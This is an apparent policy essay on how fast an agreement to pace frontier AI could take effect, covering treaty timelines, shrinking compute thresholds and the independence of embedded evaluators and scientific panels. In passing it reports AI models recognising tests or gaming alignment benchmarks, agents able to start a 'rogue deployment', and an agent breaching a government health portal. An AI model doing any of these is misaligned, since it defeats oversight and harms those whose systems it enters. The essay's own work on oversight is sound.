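An agreement to pace or halt frontier AI has to be working before a developer builds the systems that the parties want to prevent. A treaty needs three steps to reach that point: the parties agree on a text, the treaty enters into force, and inspections start working. A single step has taken anywhere from a month to more than thirty years. An informal agreement can skip ratification, but its parties still have to agree on terms and find a way to check that everyone keeps them.

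### How long past agreements took

| Agreement | Start of talks to text | Text to entry into force | Entry into force to working inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | 11 months (May 2009 to April 2010) | 10 months (February 2011) | 2 months (April 2011) |
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months (December 1986 to September 1987) | 15 months (January 1989) | No inspectors; states report their own figures |
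| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 years 11 months (August 1965 to July 1968) | 1 year 8 months (March 1970) | About 2 years for the first country, Finland (February 1972) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 years (1980 to September 1992) | 4 years 8 months (April 1997) | About 1 month (June 1997) |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 2 years 8 months (January 1994 to September 1996) | Not in force after 30 years | No inspections, though its sensors already work |
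| Council of Europe AI convention | 2 years 1 month (April 2022 to May 2024) | Not in force after 2½ years | No inspectors |
| White House Accord | 17 days (12 to 29 September 2026) | None needed | Companies are to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 |
| AI summits | No agreed pace after 3 years | – | – |

The times in the first column depend heavily on the starting point chosen. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took under three years from the first American draft, but Ireland had proposed the idea in 1958. The Montreal Protocol looks very fast partly because states had already spent several years negotiating its parent treaty, the 1985 ozone convention.

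The Chemical Weapons Convention had the slowest talks in the table but the fastest start to inspections. It could enter into force only 180 days after the sixty-fifth ratification, and a preparatory commission in The Hague used the four years of waiting to hire and train inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took less time to negotiate, but its inspections started more slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had inspectors, but each country had to negotiate its own inspection agreement with the agency. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours already had a European inspectorate, and they argued for years over how it would share the work with the agency. Their agreement took effect only in February 1977, seven years after the treaty did.

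The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has not entered into force because it requires ratification by each of forty-four named states. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, are not parties; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's sensor network has nevertheless operated provisionally for more than two decades, and it detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. So states can build much of a monitoring system before the treaty is in force, although no state can demand an on-site inspection under the test ban until then.

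#### What the 17 days bought

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September 2026, and Puel (2026) presented it to French readers the same day in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Six companies signed the White House Accord 17 days later. Every treaty in the table took much longer.

The comparison overstates the informal route's speed, however, because the companies did not agree to the slowdown Amodei had asked for. Basu summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was still proposing principles for legislation. Nobody knows yet how long it takes to reach an informal agreement on a common pace. The AI summits have not produced one either in the three years since Bletchley.

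*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time. The obstacles it lists do not include ratification: they are competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit (Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public) and opposition from President Trump.

### How much time there may be

The best-documented estimate of the current pace covers only Anthropic. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the period of comparison as March 2024 to October 2025. METR worked with internal data for eleven weeks, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most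 informative.

The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

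The AI Futures Project, which also proposed Plan A, used this estimate to revise its forecasts. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed progress. They mean roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

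There are good reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. They rely more on METR's report than on any other source, so they add little independent support to it. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the probability of the speed-up the group now infers below 4 per cent. The model may be wrong again, in either direction. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The group warns that it published quickly and may have made errors, though it doubts that any would change the main conclusions.

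METR's finding also has a less alarming explanation. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason through a problem before they answer. Anthropic's models showed a similar jump only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain later. If so, Anthropic's faster pace is real but need not keep accelerating, and the case for 2027 is weaker.

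From December 2026 to the end of 2027 is about thirteen months. None of the treaties in the table went from the start of talks to entry into force that quickly. New START, between two countries with decades of practice at arms control talks, took 21 months, and the Montreal Protocol took about 25. If the 2027 forecasts are right, only an informal agreement, or a treaty much faster than these, could be in place in time. The answer changes if advanced AI arrives later. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that automates AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. A treaty begun now that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's timetable would have its first inspections in mid-2033.

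### A limit that goes out of date

Even a treaty that takes effect before the systems it covers are built can set the wrong compute threshold, because a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Suppose that negotiators choose a limit of 10²⁶ operations on the first day of talks because they want to stop models more capable than that amount of training can produce. The treaty takes two and a half years to enter into force, slightly longer than the Montreal Protocol did. To restrain the same capability, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

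1. After one year, developers need a sixth as many operations, so the limit should be 10²⁶ / 6, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵.
2. After *t* years, it should be 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.
3. After 2.5 years, 6 to the power 2.5 is about 88, so the limit should be about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

A treaty that entered into force with its original limit would therefore allow training runs 88 times too large, or about 16 times too large if efficiency only tripled each year. Over the 17 days between Amodei's essay and the Accord, even a sixfold annual gain in efficiency would require lowering the limit by only about 8 per cent.

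Lower limits are also harder to verify. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a thousand hidden H100 chips would need more than three years to break a limit of 10²⁶, but only about two weeks to break the lower limit needed for the same effect 2.5 years later. They expect models trained at their own draft's limit of 10²⁴ to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect.

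The factor of 88 may be too high for large cuts. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help large training runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 1.1 times as efficient. If much of the sixfold annual gain comes from such innovations, a developer confined to 10²⁴ operations would not get all of it, and the limit would not have to fall quite as far.

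Recent experience still suggests that the problem is serious. Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would not have covered those models. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold at that level, used alone, had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, but by June 2026 it was recommending 10²⁵. At a sixfold annual rate, developers would offset that tenfold cut in about fifteen months.

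The disclosure also affects how long a pause could last. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause would have to be shorter. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the strongest models to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that the important question is how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. People outside the companies can't yet answer that question.

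Negotiators could limit a result of training instead of the amount of computing used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies set common limits partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient training method can't get around such a limit, because a better model has a lower loss however little computing it took. But Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Inspectors also could not check a loss limit by counting chips. They would need access to the model itself.

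### How to make a treaty faster

Much of the delay in making a treaty can come from a lack of political will, and informal talks need political will just as much. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, blames the lack of AI cooperation on rivalry between the United States and China, weak international institutions and the wealth of private companies. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It wrote this before the two countries held talks in the autumn of 2026, but they have not agreed on a pace in those talks either. Chatham House thinks that durable rules may come only after a crisis, when inaction hurts governments more than coordination does.

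The effort to destroy Syria's chemical weapons shows how fast a treaty can work when that happens. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy the weapons, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors reached Damascus 17 days later, on 1 October, before the convention entered into force for Syria on 14 October.

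The process was fast, but Syria hid part of its programme and later used chemical weapons again. The inspectors could set out within days only because the convention, their organisation and their training already existed. Governments facing an AI crisis today would have no such body to send.

#### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Inspectors could start early in Syria because its government had promised *provisional application*, which means that a state carries out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The Vienna Convention permits this if the treaty provides for it or the negotiating states agree to it. A state can normally end the arrangement by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

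Provisional application can last for decades. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never formally entered into force. Its first members began applying it provisionally in January 1948, and it governed much of world trade on that basis until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

The trade agreement also shows the limits of provisional application, because its members were required to apply some of the main rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. Similarly, an American president who applied an AI treaty provisionally could exchange data with China and prepare government data centres for inspection, but he would probably need Congress to act before he could stop a private company from training a model. Provisional application therefore saves the most time on the parts of a treaty that governments can carry out themselves.

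#### Changing the numbers without a new ratification

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties update outdated limits by *adjusting* the schedule for cutting any chemical it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification, without ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an *amendment*, which binds only the states that ratify it.

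The parties used both procedures at a meeting in London in June 1990. They adjusted the protocol to phase out the main ozone-depleting chemicals by 2000, whereas the original text would only have cut them by half. The adjustment took effect about eight months later, in March 1991. They also adopted an amendment to cover further chemicals, which did not enter into force until August 1992, more than two years after the meeting. In 1992 they adjusted the schedule again and brought the main phase-out forward to 1996.

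An AI treaty could treat its compute threshold in the same way. The duty to stay below the threshold would go in the main text, which states ratify once, and the number would go in an annex that the parties can adjust. Domestic law would have to change too, or companies would still be following the old number. For ozone, the Clean Air Act already requires the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up the American schedule if the parties to the ozone treaty speed up theirs.

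The Montreal procedure would be too slow for AI if copied exactly. A party must circulate its proposal six months before the meeting, and the change takes effect six months after notification. In that year, developers would become six times as efficient. A better annex would lower the limit automatically, say by a factor of six each year, and the parties would use adjustments to correct the schedule when efficiency improves faster or slower than they expected. Scher and colleagues' draft instead avoids the delay by letting one official tighten a limit immediately for thirty days.

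Getting the Senate's consent is the harder problem. Senators might refuse to approve a treaty under which foreign governments could later outvote the United States on what its companies may build. Requiring both Washington and Beijing to agree to any change would reassure them, but either country could then keep an obsolete limit in place by doing nothing.

#### Promises that end as quickly as they begin

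The time it takes to leave an agreement matters as well. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year once talks on a test ban began. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing by early November, without a treaty. The Soviet government announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and exploded a bomb on 1 September. By the end of October it had tested the largest nuclear weapon ever built. It had evidently prepared these tests during the moratorium.

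The moratorium held for almost three years, longer than many treaties take to enter into force. But the other two countries had almost no warning before the Soviet Union ended it. A three-month notice requirement like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have stopped the Soviet Union from preparing in secret, but it would have given the others time to prepare too. In a pacing agreement, a notice period of that length could matter a great deal, provided the departing party's data centres stayed open to inspectors until it expired.

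### Which delays come from legal form

A treaty's legal form can bring requirements for ratification, a minimum number of ratifications and a fixed waiting period. Such requirements accounted for the ten months between New START's signature and its entry into force. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of about four and a half to keep up with a delay of that length. This is a real drawback, but negotiators can reduce it through provisional application and a limit that falls over time. They can also avoid rules like the one in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which lets any one of forty-four states block entry into force indefinitely. The 1963 test ban, which had only three original parties, entered into force less than three months after the final talks began.

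The talks on chemical weapons took twelve years more because of the Cold War and disputes over inspection than because they aimed at a treaty, and those problems would have delayed any serious agreement. A large membership slows informal agreements and treaties alike. Inspectors also take as long to recruit and train for one as for the other, and nobody has yet built the secure chip monitors that either would need. Governments can start recruiting inspectors and developing monitors now, before choosing between the two.

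## Secure evidence that the parties do not control

Recruiting inspectors early saves time, but it helps only if they can see more than the parties choose to show them. Companies and governments hold most of the direct evidence about frontier AI, such as training records, unreleased models and logs of what AI agents did. A breach therefore stays hidden longer if outsiders cannot examine that evidence or tell others what they found.

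Epistemic independence can be broken down into four practical questions:

1. *Who collects the data?* An inspector who takes her own measurements depends less on a company than one who reads the company's figures. Under Basel II, for example, banks' own models produced the risk estimates that set their capital requirements.
2. *Who pays and appoints the assessor?* This includes who can refuse an assessor, dismiss one or decline to renew a contract.
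3. *Who may publish?* A company may allow an assessor to publish a conclusion but not the evidence for it.
4. *Who can compel disclosure?* Without this power, an assessor sees only what someone has agreed to show.

Some of the best evidence on the second question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the rules for a random selection of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of the measurements. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely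 to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

### Danger and compliance

The auditors in Gujarat had a number to measure and a legal limit to compare it with. AI assessors often have neither, partly because people want them to answer two separate questions, whether a system is dangerous and whether a party has kept its promise. A company could obey every compute threshold in an agreement and still build a model that breaks into other people's computers, or exceed a threshold with a model that harms nobody.

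If a promise is precise, compliance is mostly a matter of fact, and a few inspectors can establish it in private. The United States and Russia exchanged detailed missile data under New START without publishing all of it, because each had to convince only the other. Assessing danger takes more judgement, and qualified people can disagree after seeing the same evidence, so outsiders need to see the reasoning as well as the verdict. Redactions therefore weaken a finding about danger more than a finding about compliance.

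In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support either. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may also do well on an alignment benchmark only because its training taught it to game the test.

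Drafters can avoid some of this difficulty by tying duties to things inspectors can count, such as chips, but this is harder in a pacing agreement. Wagman's proposal would slow development when the share of AI research that AI does by itself rises sharply. Someone would have to estimate that share before anyone could judge whether a company had complied by slowing down.

### How groups distort what they know

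Small groups can suppress doubts. The psychologist Irving Janis called this *groupthink*, and one of his main examples was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser who opposed the plan, later reproached himself for keeping so quiet in the meetings. Many of the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis better the following year. Kennedy stayed away from some of their discussions so that they would speak freely, and brought in outside experts. A small circle of AI executives and officials could copy both practices.

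Small circles are also prone to *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if the regulator relies on the industry for knowledge, staff and goodwill. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not fully explain to the agency how the plane's new flight-control software worked. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency had ample legal power to demand information but didn't know enough to ask for the right things.

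Large groups of states have a different problem. They often have the facts but then bargain over which ones to mention.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn by invitation. It began with reviews of the company's own reports. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence since the model's release supported it.

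From 12 August to 29 October, METR had much deeper access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic gave METR internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but could decline individual requests. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

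This access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version. It said this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private one, and readers who had only the public version could not know that.

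In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

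The episode also shows how hard it would be to enforce a pacing rule based on acceleration. METR's best estimate of the speed-up in October was about 2, but it said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. If an agreement required companies to slow down once the speed-up reached 2, a company could defend the claim that it was below the threshold, and a rival could defend the claim that it was above. Staff impressions would not settle the dispute. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

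#### Free to conclude, not to show

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they still have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

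Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. This reason is convenient for Anthropic but also serious, since a full account of how it sped up its research might accelerate the AI race. The public does not need every detail, but someone outside the company with no stake in the result should be able to check METR's reading of the evidence. The writer Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees. A committee could hear the redacted evidence in private, although it would need its own experts to understand it.

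Some critics doubt that METR is independent at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

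METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome, so its social ties have not silenced it. It is harder to rule out that those ties influence what METR omits. METR was unusually frank about its omissions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It let any company withdraw without the public finding out. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly because its work depends on good relations with them.

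In the pilot, METR judged that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly could start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. But under a pacing agreement, each company would want to know whether its rivals were complying, and that requires the comparisons that METR avoided.

### The terms for embedded evaluators

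After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to admit embedded evaluators. They offered quite different terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and period | Six people, announced in October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What they may see | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
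| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusions | OpenAI can request redactions, and must formally confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

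Sam Altman had promised evaluators "employee level" access at OpenAI too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot programme much more restrictive. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, although Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

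The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish results about internal-only models. A pacing agreement would mainly concern unreleased models, because those models might be helping to build their successors. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may help the board oversee the company but gives rival companies and governments no information.

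Apollo Research attaches great importance to its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rule that if OpenAI will not confirm what an employee said in an interview, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against publishing office gossip as fact, but it also means that Apollo cannot publish an engineer's account of a breach from an interview unless OpenAI confirms it or there is separate proof.

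#### Money and removal

METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment of the company, and Transluce accepted none for its pilot. Both still depend on AI companies in other ways. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens (units of AI use) that it uses in its research. An evaluator that lost this access would struggle to do its job.

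The consulting firm Accenture has a closer financial tie. Anthropic is paying it to embed evaluators, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Such funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, though the regulator there also chose the auditors.

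OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could discourage evaluators from being lenient with a future employer. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team in advance, and both companies can decline to renew their voluntary arrangements. Amodei's November proposals for legislation include embedded evaluators. If a law only required companies to have evaluators, each company could choose a lenient one, so the law would also need to specify who appoints them and on what grounds a company may object.

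All these evaluators work inside American companies. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American non-profit's account of Anthropic, especially when most of the evidence is redacted, and the US government would be just as wary of a Chinese equivalent.

### Three months before anyone told Canberra

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

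Reporting incidents is the easiest of the four aims, yet here it took about three months, even though the company and the government involved were not adversaries. If the agent had done serious damage, the delay could have prevented Australia from containing it.

An embedded evaluator might not have helped. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements about access or redactions go to OpenAI's staff, then to its executives and the board committee. An evaluator who found a breach of a foreign government's system would need a separate right to warn that government.

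Some authorities can already compel disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to report the most serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it would probably not cover a breach with minor effects, and the report would go to California's government, not Australia's. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and model access from providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market, and to fine those that refuse. A government that wants evidence soon may get more from powers like these than from a new treaty or informal pledge.

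### Intergovernmental science

Governments have set up scientific bodies to inform them about dangers so that they don't have to rely on any one country or company. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, which assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and an elected bureau of scientists selects the authors, who are unpaid. Experts and then governments comment on the drafts.

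Governments *accept* the IPCC's scientific chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text. They *approve* each Summary for Policymakers line by line, and every government present must agree. The authors attend and can reject any wording that contradicts the chapters. This makes it hard for governments to insert false statements into the summary, though they can still remove true ones.

They used this power in Berlin in April 2014. Some governments objected to figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have suggested who should cut more, and the final summary omitted them. Robert Stavins, who led the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had deleted almost 75 per cent of the summary's text on that subject because each disliked some passages. The chapters kept the material, so readers could still see what the governments had left out.

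An AI version of the IPCC would face two extra problems. Outsiders can't measure an unreleased model the way anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, which no government can hide. The IPCC is also slow. Its sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023, longer than the time since ChatGPT's release.

#### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is quicker. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it, and the British government provides the secretariat. Countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel, who comment on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide the content and don't have to negotiate a summary line by line.

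The second edition, the work of more than a hundred experts, appeared in February 2026. It warned that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes tests before release less reliable. This problem affects every arrangement in this section, because even an evaluator with perfect access could see a model behave well only because it recognises the test. The United States, which had supported the first edition, did not back the second. The lack of US backing did not stop publication or change the text, though it might have under the IPCC's rules.

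The report draws mostly on published work. Companies can comment on drafts and offer information, but the writers cannot demand it, so they cannot tell whether a particular company has kept a promise.

#### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General proposed forty members from an open call, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers only non-military AI. Its main task is to produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research. The first is intended for a global dialogue in Geneva in July 2026.

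The broad vote gives the panel a stronger claim to represent world opinion than the Safety Report has. But the panel has no more access to company data, and the country with jurisdiction over most of the leading companies voted against its membership. The panel would therefore be a poor source of evidence about a secret training run.

#### Inspectors and the states that employ them

Inspectorates come closer to establishing whether a state is complying. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded from its own measurements of samples from North Korea's nuclear plant at Yongbyon that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency then asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could report the refusal to the Security Council but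 could not force North Korea to admit inspectors.

An international inspectorate can also contradict its most powerful member. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents purporting to show Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States had relied on the claim in its case for war. The invasion still began less than two weeks later. ElBaradei won another term in 2005 after the United States dropped its opposition.

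A treaty can protect its inspectors from a single company or a small state much better than from a member that pays a large share of the budget. In April 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the following year and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

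### Experts who talk across borders

Scientists have sometimes carried ideas between rival governments without an official mandate. Political scientists use the term *epistemic community* for a network of experts who share both knowledge and beliefs about policy. *The Emergence of Cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traces how such a community spread the idea of nuclear arms control.

In Adler's account, the community began as an American one. In the late 1950s, strategists and scientists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that rivals could make nuclear war less likely by limiting certain weapons, even if they did not disarm. A less obvious conclusion was that missile defences could be dangerous, since each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. Several of these experts joined or advised the Kennedy administration, which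 gave them the power to turn theory into policy.

They also argued the point with Soviet scientists at private meetings. At a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the American argument that missile defences were destabilising. Five years later, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited them. Adler credits the experts with supplying the shared reasoning. But the Soviet Union also had a simpler motive. It had reason to fear falling behind after the US Senate narrowly approved an American defensive system in 1969.

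Many of those conversations took place at the Pugwash Conferences, a series of scientists' meetings that began in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments still could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

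The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble Pugwash. Since October 2023 they have brought together Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on red lines that AI should not cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval and deceiving its developers. Participants at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 called for red lines that others could verify.

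None of these networks has been fully independent of the elites it advised. RAND's main sponsor was the US Air Force. Soviet scientists needed permission to attend Pugwash and reported to the state afterwards. The Chinese participants in the AI dialogues include a former vice foreign minister, Fu Ying, and a former president of Baidu, Zhang Ya-Qin. Leaders listened to such people partly because they already knew and trusted them, so an expert with no ties might speak more freely but be unable to get leaders to listen.

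The networks also overlap. Bengio has taken part in the dialogues and chairs the Safety Report, so when the two agree, a minister should not count them as two wholly separate opinions. The networks are most useful for reaching a common view of danger. They cannot show that either country is keeping a promise. The arms control experts did not have to do so, because satellites let each superpower count the other's missile sites for itself.

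### How the arrangements score

The table scores each arrangement 0 if the parties under scrutiny control the matter, 1 if they share control or can obstruct it, and 2 if they have little control. For scientific bodies, the parties include governments as well as companies. The scores are judgements, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Arrangement | Collects the data | Pays and appoints | May publish | Can compel disclosure |
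|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Transluce inside AI companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accenture inside Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| IPCC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| International AI Safety Report | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| UN scientific panel | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| IAEA inspectors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pugwash and the AI dialogues | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because freedom to publish is of little use to an assessor with no inside information. METR learned far more about Anthropic than either scientific panel could, despite its lower score for publishing. The IAEA gets only 1 for publishing because much of what its inspectors find is confidential, and only 1 for compulsion because North Korea could refuse inspections.

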